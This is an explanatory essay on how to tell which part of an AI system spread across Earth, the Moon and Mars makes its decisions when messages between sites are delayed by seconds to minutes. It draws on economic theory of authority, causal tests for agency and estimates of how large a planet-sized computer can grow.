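# Finding the decision-making part of an AI system whose components are separated by large delays

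## What it means for a spread-out AI system to decide

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can consist of programs that run in several data centres, or aboard several machines, and exchange messages so that they work as a whole. Usually the messages travel so fast, compared with the work at each place, that nobody has to ask where in the system a choice was made. The question becomes hard when the places are so far apart that each can take thousands of steps of thought or action before a message from another arrives. It is then unclear which part decides, how one part's choice could bind the others, and whether the whole is one agent or a group of them. Spacecraft operators and economists who study firms have worked on versions of this problem in which people take the place of the programs.

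An agent, here, is a system that takes in information and chooses actions to further some aims. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each thing the agent might observe, such as folding the solar panels if the wind passes a certain speed. One part of a system can work out a policy and send it to another part, which may carry it out a year later. This is much of the reason it is hard to say which part decides.

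### One system on Earth, the Moon and Mars

Suppose one AI system has three sites: a hub on Earth and outposts on the Moon and Mars. Part of the system runs, senses and acts at each site. Each outpost has its own drills, vehicles and power supply.

Radio signals take 1.3 seconds each way between Earth and the Moon (ASU News, *New virtual approach to science in space*, 2017), so the Apollo crews' conversations with Houston had gaps of almost three seconds. The speed of light sets only the minimum delay, and Parisi, McTigue and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations*, expect round trips of 4 to 14 seconds for Artemis, NASA's current programme of crewed Moon missions.

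NASA's *Mars Fact Sheet* (Williams, 2007) gives Mars's distance from Earth as between 55.7 and 401.3 million kilometres. Light takes between 186 and 1,339 seconds, or about 3 to 22 minutes, to travel that distance one way, so an answer takes at least twice as long. NASA also gives the public rounder one-way figures of 4 and 24 minutes, but the distances listed with them, 35 and 250 million miles, correspond to 3.1 and 22.4 minutes.

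About every 26 months, the Sun passes between Earth and Mars and disturbs the signal. McBrayer, Chai and Judd found in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions* that every mission they modelled would lose two to three weeks of contact this way. A relay spacecraft well to one side of the Sun could carry messages around it, but this would add roughly five minutes in each direction.

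### Whose computation, and whose word

"Which part decides?" combines two questions: which site's computation determines what the system does, and which site's instructions the others must follow.

Suppose the Mars outpost needs a new well and has surveyed forty spots. The system's rules forbid drilling without approval from the hub on Earth. Programs on Mars rank the spots and send the hub the name of the best one with a short summary. The hub confirms that the request is in order and that there is power to spare, then approves it. If the programs had ranked a different spot first, the hub would have approved that one, and the well would have been drilled there instead. So the computation that chose the spot ran on Mars. The authority to drill, however, lay with the hub, because the Moon outpost ships a drill head only after the hub approves, and a refusal would have prevented the drilling.

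Economists make the same distinction within firms. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Shareholders have limited control over directors, directors often follow the top executives, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. In their account, a superior can always reverse a subordinate's choice but won't do so when the subordinate is much better informed and the two have similar enough objectives.

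Their model makes this exact. A superior and a subordinate look into a set of possible projects, and at most one will go ahead. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed superior picks its own favourite. An uninformed one approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because choosing blindly could do real damage. The superior's expected gain is

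$$u_P = E\,B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

where *B* is the superior's profit from the project it likes best, *α* is the fraction of that profit it can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and *g<sub>P</sub>(E)* is the cost of becoming informed. The subordinate's choice goes through with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Put *E* at 0.1 and *e* at 0.9, as might suit a hub that sees only summaries, and the subordinate in effect chooses 81 per cent of the time. The superior chooses 10 per cent of the time, and in the remaining 9 per cent neither has the information and nothing happens. The superior holds all the formal authority throughout.

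The fraction *α* carries over to the system on three worlds, and it matters a good deal. If the hub and the outpost have exactly the same aims, *α* is 1 and the hub loses nothing by approving an informed proposal unread, but it loses something with every unread approval if their aims have drifted apart. The argument about effort is less certain to carry over. Aghion and Tirole hold that a subordinate who cannot be overruled has more reason to gather information, and they count this among the main benefits of giving authority away, but a program may gather information simply because its designers built it to.

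The assumption that the hub can always reverse the outpost's choice fails at a distance, since the reversal may reach Mars after the drill has gone in. Aghion and Tirole list urgency among the things that give subordinates more real authority, because it leaves the superior little time to investigate. But a light delay creates urgency that no extra staff or computing power on Earth can relieve.

The two answers can also differ in the other direction. Suppose the Mars outpost may close the landing field, and every approaching ship has to obey. The outpost closes the field according to a policy that the hub on Earth worked out long before, with limits for wind and dust. The order comes from Mars, but most of the computation behind it took place on Earth. Some had to happen on Mars, where instruments measured the wind.

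### Authority and discretion

A binding decision is a choice that the other sites will carry out, or at least not contradict, once they learn of it. Because messages are delayed, the Mars outpost may keep drilling for twenty minutes after the hub cancels the well, but it has not violated the decision if it was still waiting for the message. Several sites can also make a binding decision together by voting.

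Authority is the standing to make decisions that bind other sites, and it is usually limited in scope. Aghion and Tirole quote the economist Herbert Simon's 1951 definition, under which a worker accepts a boss's choices only if they fall within a given set, the worker's "area of acceptance". A hub might likewise have authority over where an outpost drills but not over whether the outpost shuts itself down.

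Discretion is freedom to choose within limits that another part sets and can change. If the hub lets the Mars outpost put a well anywhere within ten kilometres of the base, the outpost has discretion, because the hub can reduce the limit to five kilometres tomorrow. The outpost would have authority if the system's rules permanently gave it the choice of wells, and the hub and the Moon outpost had to plan around its choices. Aghion and Tirole make a similar distinction, because under what they call delegation, the superior cannot overrule the agent.

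When the hub withdraws the outpost's discretion, the message takes up to 22 minutes to arrive. Until then, the outpost behaves exactly as it would if the choice were its own by right. An observer who watched only the drilling could not tell whether the outpost held the choice by right or with the hub's permission until the message arrived and the outpost either complied or did not.

### One agent or several

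An integrated agent is a system whose parts act on one set of aims and one body of information that they continually reconcile. A federation is a group of agents that keep their own judgement but follow shared rules for deciding some matters together.

Disagreements can help distinguish an integrated agent from a federation. Suppose the Mars outpost favours a well to the north and the hub favours one to the south. In an integrated agent, this can only mean that the two sites have different information or that one has not finished its calculations, so the disagreement should end once each has everything the other has. In a federation, it may remain even after a complete exchange of records, because the members weigh the same facts differently. They then need a rule to settle it, such as taking a vote or letting Mars decide about wells and Earth about launches.

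An outpost with its own aims is not part of an integrated agent in the sense used here, even if it always yields to the hub. Aghion and Tirole would count it as integrated, because they use "integration" for any arrangement in which the superior keeps formal authority. Their point that a structure can be unified on paper but more or less unified in practice holds for both senses. The phrase "continually reconciled" also allows for degrees. An outpost on Mars can only match its records to Earth's as they stood at least three minutes earlier, and whether that is good enough depends on how much happens during the delay.

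### How long is a long delay?

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a review of the physical limits on very large computers, compares the delay with the speed of the work at each place:

$$S = \frac{\text{length}}{\text{signal speed} \times \text{time of one step}}$$

The delay ratio, *S*, is the number of local steps that pass while a message crosses the system. The crossing time is the system's length divided by its signal speed. For a human brain, Sandberg takes a length of 0.1 metres, a signal speed of 100 metres a second and a step of a thousandth of a second, which makes *S* about 1.

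| System | One-way delay | One step | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessor of 1999 (Sandberg) | not given | not given | 0.01 to 0.001 |
| Human brain (Sandberg) | 0.001 s | 0.001 s | about 1 |
| Internet (Sandberg) | up to hundreds of milliseconds | not given | about 3 |
| Earth and Moon | 1.3 s | 0.1 s | 13 |
| Earth and Mars, closest | 186 s | 0.1 s | about 1,860 |
| Earth and Mars, farthest | 1,339 s | 0.1 s | about 13,390 |

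Sandberg's values are rough. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, an undated post on his blog, gives a ratio of anywhere from 0.1 to 10 for the brain and about 0.3 for a microprocessor, which is at least thirty times the 1999 figure. This uncertainty doesn't affect the comparison with Mars, which differs by a factor of a thousand or more from anything people ordinarily think of as one mind. Sandberg also uses the ratio to derive a limit on the size of a single mind running at human speed.

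The choice of step affects *S* more than the rounding does. A tenth of a second is slow for a computer, and is half the 200 milliseconds that Lester and Thronson (2011), in *Human Space Exploration and Human Space Flight*, give for the reaction time of the human eye and hand. With a step of a thousandth of a second, *S* for Mars rises to between 186,000 and 1.3 million. If the step is instead one daily revision of a construction plan, *S* is between 0.002 and 0.015, about what Sandberg gave for the parts of a single chip. So the delay ratio of the system on Earth and Mars depends on the work it is doing. The system could well be a single agent when planning next year's buildings, for which it is tightly joined, but not when steering a vehicle, for which it is loosely joined.

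### Why a faster connection does not help

Better equipment will not remove the delays, because it mainly increases bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries each second. The time for a whole message to arrive is the travel time plus the size of the message divided by the bandwidth, and more bandwidth shortens only the second part.

Cheshire (1996), in *It's the Latency, Stupid*, worked this through for the telephone modems of the time. Ten characters took 2.4 milliseconds to send, but the modems added a fixed delay of 100 milliseconds, so the message took 102.4. Sending each of the 80 bits over its own telephone line would still have left the 100-millisecond delay. That delay was a fault of the modem, which a buyer could replace, whereas the delay between planets comes from the distance.

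Recent hardware sends data faster but has not shortened the transit time. In December 2023 a laser link streamed video to Earth from the Psyche spacecraft at 267 megabits a second, according to JPL's *NASA's Deep Space Communications Demo Exceeds Project Expectations* (2025). The spacecraft was over 19 million miles away, so each frame took more than a minute and a half to arrive. At that rate a thousand-bit order takes about four millionths of a second to send, then spends the same minute and a half in transit. A terabyte of an outpost's records would take more than eight hours to send, so a faster link would help a great deal. Bandwidth therefore matters for synchronisation, in which sites bring their records or memories into line, but it does almost nothing for a short question that needs a quick reply.

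### When the delay matters

Decisions can stay on Earth even when the delay ratio is large. Lester and Thronson note that in 2011 a signal took more than a day to travel to either Voyager probe and back, yet people on Earth still directed both. With a step of a tenth of a second, the delay ratio was above 430,000. The delay did little harm because operating Voyager is simple and little aboard has to happen immediately. Sandberg makes the same point about messages on Earth, where a minute's delay is usually acceptable for an e-mail but too long for a frame of video.

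What counts is whether a site must act before an answer can arrive. Let *T* be the time left before the outpost has to act, *d* the one-way delay and *h* the time the hub needs to work out a reply. The outpost can leave the choice to the hub if

$$T \geq 2d + h$$

and otherwise it has to act on what it already has. The choice of a well can wait 45 minutes, or until the Sun is out of the way. A drill that starts to jam cannot. On the Moon, where 2*d* is a few seconds, the hub can take part in far more, though still not in catching a falling tool. Even when there is time to ask, the reply rests on old news. The outpost's report has to travel to Earth and the order has to travel back, so an order from the hub reflects conditions on Mars at least 6 minutes earlier, and 45 when the planets are farthest apart.

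Human spaceflight faces the same inequality. Mission Control now has more than 80 people on hand during daytime operations, and nearly all the creative problem-solving happens on the ground. Parisi and colleagues expect the crew to take over that work on a flight to Mars, at least in emergencies. There is little evidence on how well this works. Only four of the 22 papers in their review dealt with problem-solving under a Mars-like delay, and all four used a delay of five minutes each way rather than 22 minutes.

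The hub can pass work to Mars and still keep the authority, and even some of the computation. If the designers foresaw the jammed drill, the outpost may only need to look up the hub's instruction for it. Otherwise, the outpost has to work out an answer itself. The drill might stop at the same moment in both cases, so someone who saw only the stopped drill would not know which site's computation had stopped it.

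## A causal test for finding the part that decides

Once stopping a jammed drill no longer helps, the Mars outpost's behavior starts to show whether it worked out for itself that the drill should stop or only looked up the hub's instruction. If it worked out the answer itself, it can work out a new one, but if it has only the instruction, it will keep stopping the drill until a new instruction arrives.

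*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases a formal test on this kind of difference. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm is an agent because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

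### A mouse on ice

The test uses causal graphs, which are sets of variables joined by arrows. An arrow goes from one variable to another if changing the first, while keeping the rest fixed, would change the second. Experimenters find the arrows by intervening, which means setting a variable themselves instead of leaving it to its usual causes.

In the paper's main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and goes left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The graph has three variables: the mouse's choice *D*, its position *X* and whether it gets the cheese, *U*. One arrow runs from *D* to *X* and another from *X* to *U*. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

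$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it heads left, the chance is 0.30. When the experimenter lowers *q* to 0.1, the two chances swap, and a mouse that knows about the change heads left. It would also switch if only the ice got worse and *p* fell below a half, because heading left would then be the likelier way to end up on the right.

The numbers *p* and *q* describe how one variable depends on another. Kenton and colleagues treat them as variables too, and call them mechanisms. Every ordinary variable has a mechanism. For *X* it is the slipperiness of the floor, for *U* it is the placement of the cheese, and for *D* it is the mouse's policy. The idea comes from the mechanised games of *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), in which players' policies can depend on the rules that govern the game.

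Pushing the mouse to the left once is an intervention on its position. The mouse has already chosen, so its policy doesn't change. Resurfacing the floor for all later runs is an intervention on a mechanism, and the mouse can learn about the change and adapt. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse back in the middle repeatedly and recording its policy only once it has finished learning.

### From experiments to decisions and aims

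The algorithm first draws the arrows. For every pair of variables, including mechanisms, the experimenter holds all the others fixed, varies one of the pair and checks whether the other changes. In the mouse example, this gives arrows to the policy from the slipperiness of the floor and from how the cheese is placed.

Two more experiments show that the mouse cares about its position only as a way to get cheese. The first cuts the link between position and cheese, so that the mouse is equally likely to get cheese wherever it stands. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, though it would still adapt to anything it wanted for its own sake. The second cuts the link between the mouse's choice and its position. The mouse then stops adapting to the cheese as well, as we would expect if it was adapting for the sake of what its choice would bring about. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow terminal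 if the response persists after the first kind of cut but disappears after the second. Only the arrow from the placing of the cheese to the policy is terminal.

A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and a utility, meaning something that an agent wants for its own sake, if a terminal arrow starts from its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. So the mouse's choice is a decision, the cheese is its utility, and the mouse's position is neither.

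Kenton and colleagues prove that the labels are correct under several assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change and must not switch between equally good policies for no reason. The experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way, and the agents must be able to find out about these changes. A real outpost would meet these conditions only approximately.

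### Three versions of the Mars outpost

Kenton and colleagues' test also applies to the drill on Mars, although they do not discuss systems whose parts are far apart. Here the action is the drill's speed, and the aim is the number of metres drilled. An experimenter replaces the old bit, which works best at 60 revolutions a minute, with one that works best at 120. This is an intervention on a mechanism because it changes how speed affects depth.

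Suppose the outpost's instruments take 10 minutes to reveal the difference, and the outpost immediately sends the readings to the hub. The outpost needs 1 minute to make a new plan and the hub needs 5. Messages take 3.1 to 22.3 minutes each way.

In the first version, the outpost follows a fixed table from the hub that gives a speed for each kind of rock. The outpost keeps drilling at 60. The hub's policy for writing tables responds on Earth 18 to 37 minutes after the swap, and the new table reaches the drill 21 to 60 minutes after the swap. If the experimenter holds the table fixed, the drill stays at 60 no matter how long anyone waits, so the hub makes the decision.

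In the second version, the outpost replans for itself. The speed rises to 120 after 11 minutes even if the experimenter holds fixed everything the hub sends, so the outpost makes the decision.

In the third, the outpost replans within limits set by the hub, at first 40 to 80 revolutions a minute. After 11 minutes the outpost raises the speed to 80, the upper limit. The hub then raises that limit to 150. A minute after the message arrives, the outpost raises the speed to 120. Both the outpost's policy for choosing speeds and the hub's policy for setting limits have responded.

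| Version | Whose policy responds | When the drill speed changes | Final speed if the hub's messages stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed table from the hub | Hub's | After 21 to 60 minutes | 60 |
| Outpost replans freely | Outpost's | After 11 minutes | 120 |
| Outpost replans within limits | Outpost's, then hub's | After 11 minutes, then after 22 to 61 | 80 |

The size of the change matters in the third version. If the new bit worked best at 75, the outpost could adapt within its limits and the hub would have no reason to move them. The results would then look the same as those of an independent outpost. The algorithm therefore tries every possible setting of a mechanism and draws the arrow if any setting makes a difference.

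In the third version, both sites adapt in pursuit of the same goal, metres drilled, so the algorithm would count them as one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this kind of merging as a mistake. In their example, a human and a robot have the same utility, and the algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues hope that later work will distinguish the two. For a hub and an outpost, the merged answer may be right, since an integrated agent does have one set of aims. But an integrated agent must also have one continually reconciled body of information. The labels don't test for that, so two sites that had the same aims but never compared records could still be counted as one agent.

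### How long the observer waits

Suppose an observer on Mars inspects the drill 15 minutes after the experimenter changes the bit. With the fixed table, nothing has responded yet, so the observer finds no agent. With limits, the observer finds only the outpost. After two hours, the observer finds the hub in both versions. If the Sun is blocking the signal, finding the hub could take weeks.

Let *m* be the time the instruments need, *r* the outpost's planning time, *h* the hub's and *d* the one-way delay. The outpost's response appears after *m* + *r*, and the hub's can't appear on Mars before

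$$m + 2d + h$$

An observer who stops between these two times will miss the hub, however much authority it has. On the Moon, the travel time adds less than three seconds, so this mistake would be much harder to make.

The paper's rule, to read off a policy only after learning has finished, avoids this in theory, but strictly it requires infinitely many runs. Waiting longer also gives more parties time to influence the result. A year after the swap, engineers on Earth may have rewritten the outpost's planning program, and the drill's behaviour would then reflect their decisions too. The test therefore finds the set of parts that can respond within a given time.

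The natural time limit to use for any particular decision is the time left before someone has to act. When a drill is jamming, that leaves only the outpost as a candidate. But when the decision is which drill bits to send on next year's supply ship, an observer who stopped after 15 minutes would be stopping far too early.

Methods for finding causal graphs often don't account for delays. *DODO* (2025), an algorithm that recovers a causal graph by intervening on one variable after another, assumes that every effect appears in the same step as its cause. If it were applied to the first version with one-minute steps, it would miss the arrow that runs through Earth.

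### Variables, policies and designers

The answer also depends on which variables the experimenter puts in the graph. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer. A designer's blueprint determines the thermometer, whose readings are correct or not. With all three in the graph, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out the readings instead makes the thermometer the utility.

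The hub's table is like the blueprint. A graph with variables for the drill's speed and the metres drilled, but none for the table, would show the speed as a decision in all three versions. It would not show that the choice came from Earth in the first. Accordingly, the abstract of the journal version, Kenton et al.'s *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, claims to find agents only for a given set of variables. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further and argues that agency always depends on commitments the observer makes, including where to draw the boundary of the system. An observer could reasonably draw it around the outpost alone or around all three sites.

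This does not make the test arbitrary for every purpose. Someone who wants the drill to run differently needs to know whether to inform the hub or the outpost, so they have good reason to include a variable for each. Kenton and colleagues also advise modellers to use only variables they know how to measure and set.

Settling what counts as a policy is harder. Ryan Carey, who had worked with one of the authors on causal models of agents, asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Carey was commenting on *Discovering Agents* (2022), zac_kenton's post announcing the paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

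His doubt applies to the drill. If the hub's table had an extra row for speeding up whenever progress is slow, the drill would speed up within minutes of the swap, although the table had not changed. The planning program in the second version is also fixed. One could describe it as an enormous table that gives a speed for every possible history of readings, and on that description its policy would never change either. The same difficulty arises with an AI model that stops learning after training but reads about the new bit and revises its plan.

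Tom Everitt, another co-author, agreed that the method relies on a division between policies and everything else, and pointed to an appendix that derives one from repetition. In each round, an algorithm uses a rule to pick one of several options, and the results of earlier rounds change the rule. The rule is the policy, and the changes between rounds are the adaptation. For the drill, though, someone still has to decide how long a round lasts. If a round lasts a minute, speeding up after a slow round is a change of policy. If it lasts as long as drilling a whole well, the same behaviour is part of a single policy. Choosing the length of a round therefore raises much the same problem as choosing how long to wait.

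Designers and training processes can also count as parts of agents. A thermostat isn't an agent by itself, because it would not adapt if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent. Kenton and colleagues say that most programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, are likewise agents only together with their training process, because the policy is usually frozen once training ends.

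This could make almost any artefact part of an agent. They accept that this may seem inconvenient but think it is correct, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Everitt similarly replied to Carey that a reflex reflects a choice by evolution. He also suggested a narrower class of "proper agents", which adapt without anyone redesigning or retraining them, but called his thoughts on it half-developed. The outpost with the fixed table would not be in this class, because it depends on the hub for every revision.

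Twenty variables make 380 ordered pairs. At two hours each, one experiment per pair would take about a month, and most pairs need several. Some of the experiments would also wreck the drill. Kenton suggested merging variables if the experiments became too demanding. He expected that this would rarely hide the presence of agency, though it could change the number of agents, but he had no results to support this. Everitt thought practical algorithms were almost irrelevant because the work was mainly valuable for clarifying concepts. A simulation would be cheaper and safer, provided that the simulated hub and outpost adapt as the real ones would.

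### Judging by behaviour alone

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, need no interventions. They take a record of what a system observed and did, and compare two ways of explaining it. One treats the system as a device that follows a rule from observations to actions. The other treats it as an agent that has a goal and mostly takes the best action towards it. If both start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is

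$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

where *M<sub>g</sub>* is the probability of the recorded actions averaged over the possible goals, and *M<sub>d</sub>* is their probability averaged over the possible rules.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal was to reach one of the balloons. A device reacted to the type of cell ahead, out of six, and to its last move, out of four, which allows 4<sup>24</sup>, or more than 10<sup>14</sup>, different rules. The method classed some paths as made by agents and others as made by devices. A system could still count as an agent if it changed its goal only rarely. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that the method was tested only in small grids like this one.

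The two approaches disagree about simple machines. Orseau and colleagues consider a thermostat a borderline case, because its rule and its goal are about equally easy to state. They think there is a strong case for describing AlphaGo's policy network, part of a program that plays the board game Go, as an agent even when it only reacts to the position, because its goal is to win but its rule is a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers. By the same reasoning, a table from the hub with thousands of rows could make the outpost look like an agent. While the old bit stays in place, an outpost with a good table and an outpost that plans for itself might leave identical records, and the method would then give them the same probability. It could detect that the drilling has a purpose without showing which site's computation supplied that purpose.

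Kenton and colleagues also object that a method that considers only what a system actually does may mistake an accidental success for agency, as with the rock in the pipe. They add that such a method struggles when there are few possible behaviours. For example, the description of a single choice between left and right is already so short that no goal can shorten it.

Records are easy to get because an outpost would send logs to Earth anyway. Over a few years, those logs would include unplanned events such as worn bits and dust storms. If the drill repeatedly adapted within 11 minutes when a signal's round trip to the hub took 40, the hub could not have sent those changes in response. A later change would be harder to interpret, because nobody held one site fixed while the other responded.

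The two outposts are also hard to tell apart using more recent measures of behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores a policy against a given utility function. For each attainable level of utility, the method finds the most random policy that reaches it, then checks how well the best of these policies predicts the actual one. A high score suggests that the system did not succeed by accident. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that no such score is objective, since it only indicates how well a model fits the system.

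In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers compared actions with goals and also tried to decode goal-relevant information from a language model's internal activity before and after it reasoned. A similar check on Mars might show that an outpost that plans contains information about how speed affects depth, while one that only looks up speeds does not. Finding the information would not prove that the outpost had used it, so one would still want to change the bit.

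### When several parts make one agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) extend the causal approach to groups in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They treat a group as one agent if a simpler causal model that replaces the group with a single agent correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

Jørgensen and colleagues take their first case from Kenton and colleagues. In an actor-critic program, a part called the critic estimates the reward for each action, and a part called the actor takes the action with the highest estimate. The critic aims for accurate estimates and the actor for a high estimate, so neither aims directly at the reward. Suppose the hub on Earth rated the forty possible wells in this way and the outpost drilled the one with the highest rating. Neither site would be aiming directly at water, but together they would be searching for it. Kenton and colleagues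 found two agents in the detailed graph and one in a coarser graph that left out the critic, and held that both graphs were accurate. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the coarser model is valid and that its one agent maximises the reward.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, a group of parts whose policies never respond to anything is not an agent except in a trivial sense. The exception is needed because every system maximises a utility that is the same in all outcomes. One condition is that the simpler model must preserve every distinction in what the group can observe. Where the conditions hold, a group of outposts with permanent tables cannot be a nontrivial agent, however well the tables fit together, because at least one part has to adapt.

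A simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues suggests that collective agency comes in degrees. In it, five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens voted on how much to pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. They compared the errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the old levels. The single-agent model reduced the error by 88.6 per cent when each country used median voting, and by 95 per cent under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which is designed so that voters do best by voting honestly. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for the whole country, the model did 9.3 per cent worse than the baseline. So whether a country behaved like one agent depended heavily on its rule for combining votes. The simulation computes only the outcome after all the citizens have adjusted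 to one another, so it doesn't test groups in which news of a change is still spreading.

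## A planet-sized computer organised in layers

Light takes about 0.04 seconds to cross a computer the size of a planet. A processor that takes one step every nanosecond takes 40 million steps in that time, so at any moment recent changes in one part of the machine have not yet reached others. Members of an internet mailing list, including Sandberg, began calling such machines Jupiter brains in the early 1990s. In a reply to a reader of *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg wrote that one might house a single gigantic intellect or a society of minds, and his calculations bear on which is possible.

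### How large a machine can be and stay in step

Suppose every part of a spherical computer has to hear from every other part once per cycle. The two points farthest apart in a sphere of radius *R* are 2*R* apart, so a signal moving at the speed of light, *c*, takes 2*R*/*c* to get from one to the other. This has to be less than the length of the cycle, *t*, which gives

$$R < \frac{tc}{2}$$

If a part has to send a request and receive the answer within one cycle, the signal crosses twice and the limit falls to *tc*/4.

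A computer with a cycle of one nanosecond must have a radius below 15 centimetres, or 7.5 centimetres if its parts need replies within the same cycle. For a planet with a radius of 6,000 kilometres, slightly smaller than the Earth, the shortest possible cycle is 0.04 seconds, which allows at most 25 cycles a second, or 12.5 with replies. Optical fibre lowers these rates further because it carries signals at only about 70 per cent of the speed of light. An average message arrives in about half the maximum time, but a machine whose parts must stay in step has to wait for the slowest message.

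In 1999 Sandberg estimated that a human-like mind running at normal speed could extend about 30,000 kilometres before delays began to slow it down. He reasoned that the human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds. Light covers 30,000 kilometres in 100 milliseconds, so his figure allows for one crossing in that time, or a crossing and a reply in 200. This distance is more than twice the width of the Earth. The Moon is about 13 times as far away, so a mind with parts on both the Earth and the Moon would have to think about 13 times more slowly to act as a whole. A mind that stretched from the Earth to Mars when the planets are farthest apart would need 3.7 hours for a second's worth of human thought.

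### Fast modules under slower levels

The human brain as a whole is also slow, yet people can react quickly. Sandberg attributes this to how the brain divides its work. Low-level systems do most of the basic processing and often manage perception and behaviour on their own. Slower systems, each made up of many of these faster ones, regulate them when necessary. He conjectures that a mind could have many more levels than ours and so grow much larger without losing its unity at the top.

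Cars also work on several timescales. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a paper on the effects of ever faster computing, Sandberg (2018) writes that an airbag's control unit decides within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash whether to fire the airbag. Planning a trip takes minutes, and driving involves decisions over seconds or tens of seconds, so a driver could not approve the airbag in time.

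Suppose a coolant pipe bursts in a planet-sized computer with three layers. The bottom layer consists of modules 15 centimetres in radius, with a cycle of a nanosecond. The middle layer consists of regions 150 kilometres in radius, with a cycle of a millisecond. The top layer spans the planet and has a cycle of 0.04 seconds.

The modules beside the pipe heat up. Each module decides only whether its own temperature is over a limit that the top layer set last year. If it is, the module halts within a few nanoseconds and loses whatever it was working on.

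A few milliseconds later, the region has counted the halted modules. It moves their work to idle modules and routes coolant around the break. The region has to choose where the work goes, with no advance information about which modules would be free.

News of the burst takes up to 0.04 seconds to reach the farthest parts of the top layer. The region can no longer finish a long climate simulation on time, so the top layer has to choose between postponing the simulation and taking capacity from another region. It also lowers the temperature limit for every module cooled by the same kind of pipe. The new limit takes up to another 0.04 seconds to arrive. By then, even if the top layer decided instantly, a module on the far side of the planet could have run 80 million cycles since the burst.

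### Zeus, a sphere made mostly of wiring

Sandberg sketches three enormous computers in an appendix to his 1999 review. One, called Zeus, is a nearly solid sphere of diamond-like material, 9,000 kilometres in radius and 1.8 times as heavy as the Earth. A shield protects it from radiation, and fusion reactors outside the shield supply its power.

Zeus consists of nodes that process or store information, each 0.3 millimetres across. Sandberg gets this size by setting the delay ratio within a node to 1, so that light crosses a node in one step of a picosecond, a thousandth of a nanosecond. Every node has about 100 links. Only one in a hundred goes to a remote node, but the remote links take up about 2,200 times as much room as the nodes. He therefore puts the nodes in a layer 1,350 metres thick around the outside and fills the interior with connections. His count of 5 × 10<sup>37</sup> nodes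 can't be right, since the layer has room for only about 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> nodes of that size.

A node performs about 40 billion steps while a message travels to a typical node elsewhere on the sphere. Zeus has no central processor, so a level that regulated all of it would have to be a slow exchange among nodes across the surface. One could time such a level's decisions to within a few hundredths of a second, but they would not happen in any particular place.

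How loosely a machine's parts are coupled depends on the length of its processing steps as well as its size. Uranos, a swarm of structures orbiting a star at the Earth's distance from the Sun, has average internal delays of 11 minutes, about as long as a message takes to reach Mars. Chronos, a ball of quark matter on the scale of 100 kilometres, is by far the smallest of the three machines, but its steps are so short that it has the largest delay ratio, about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup>.

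### Cannell's argument that fast minds drift apart

Faster steps make the parts of a machine less tightly connected, and faster thinking should do the same to a civilisation. Cannell (2011) argues this from history in *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong. For much of history, a message could take months to cross a continent, more than a billion times the roughly one millisecond a neuron takes to fire. New ideas arose in each place much faster than they could travel, so cultures fragmented and dialects became separate languages. A message now crosses the world in 200 to 300 milliseconds, and Cannell thinks cultures are now converging instead. Minds that ran on fast electronics would reverse this trend, because they would have many more thoughts during the same delay.

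He considers minds that think a million or a billion times faster than people. The table below shows both cases, assuming a message takes 0.2 seconds to cross the world. It also includes the journey from Mars and Sandberg's 30,000 kilometres, scaled down. Times and speeds are as the fast mind would experience them.

| | Human speed | Million-fold | Billion-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second on a clock | 1 second | 11.6 days | 32 years |
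| Distance light covers in a second | 300,000 km | 300 m | 30 cm |
| Message across the world | 0.2 seconds | 2.3 days | 6.3 years |
| Message from Mars to Earth | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 42 years | 5,900 to 42,000 years |
| Widest human-like mind | 30,000 km | 30 m | 3 cm |

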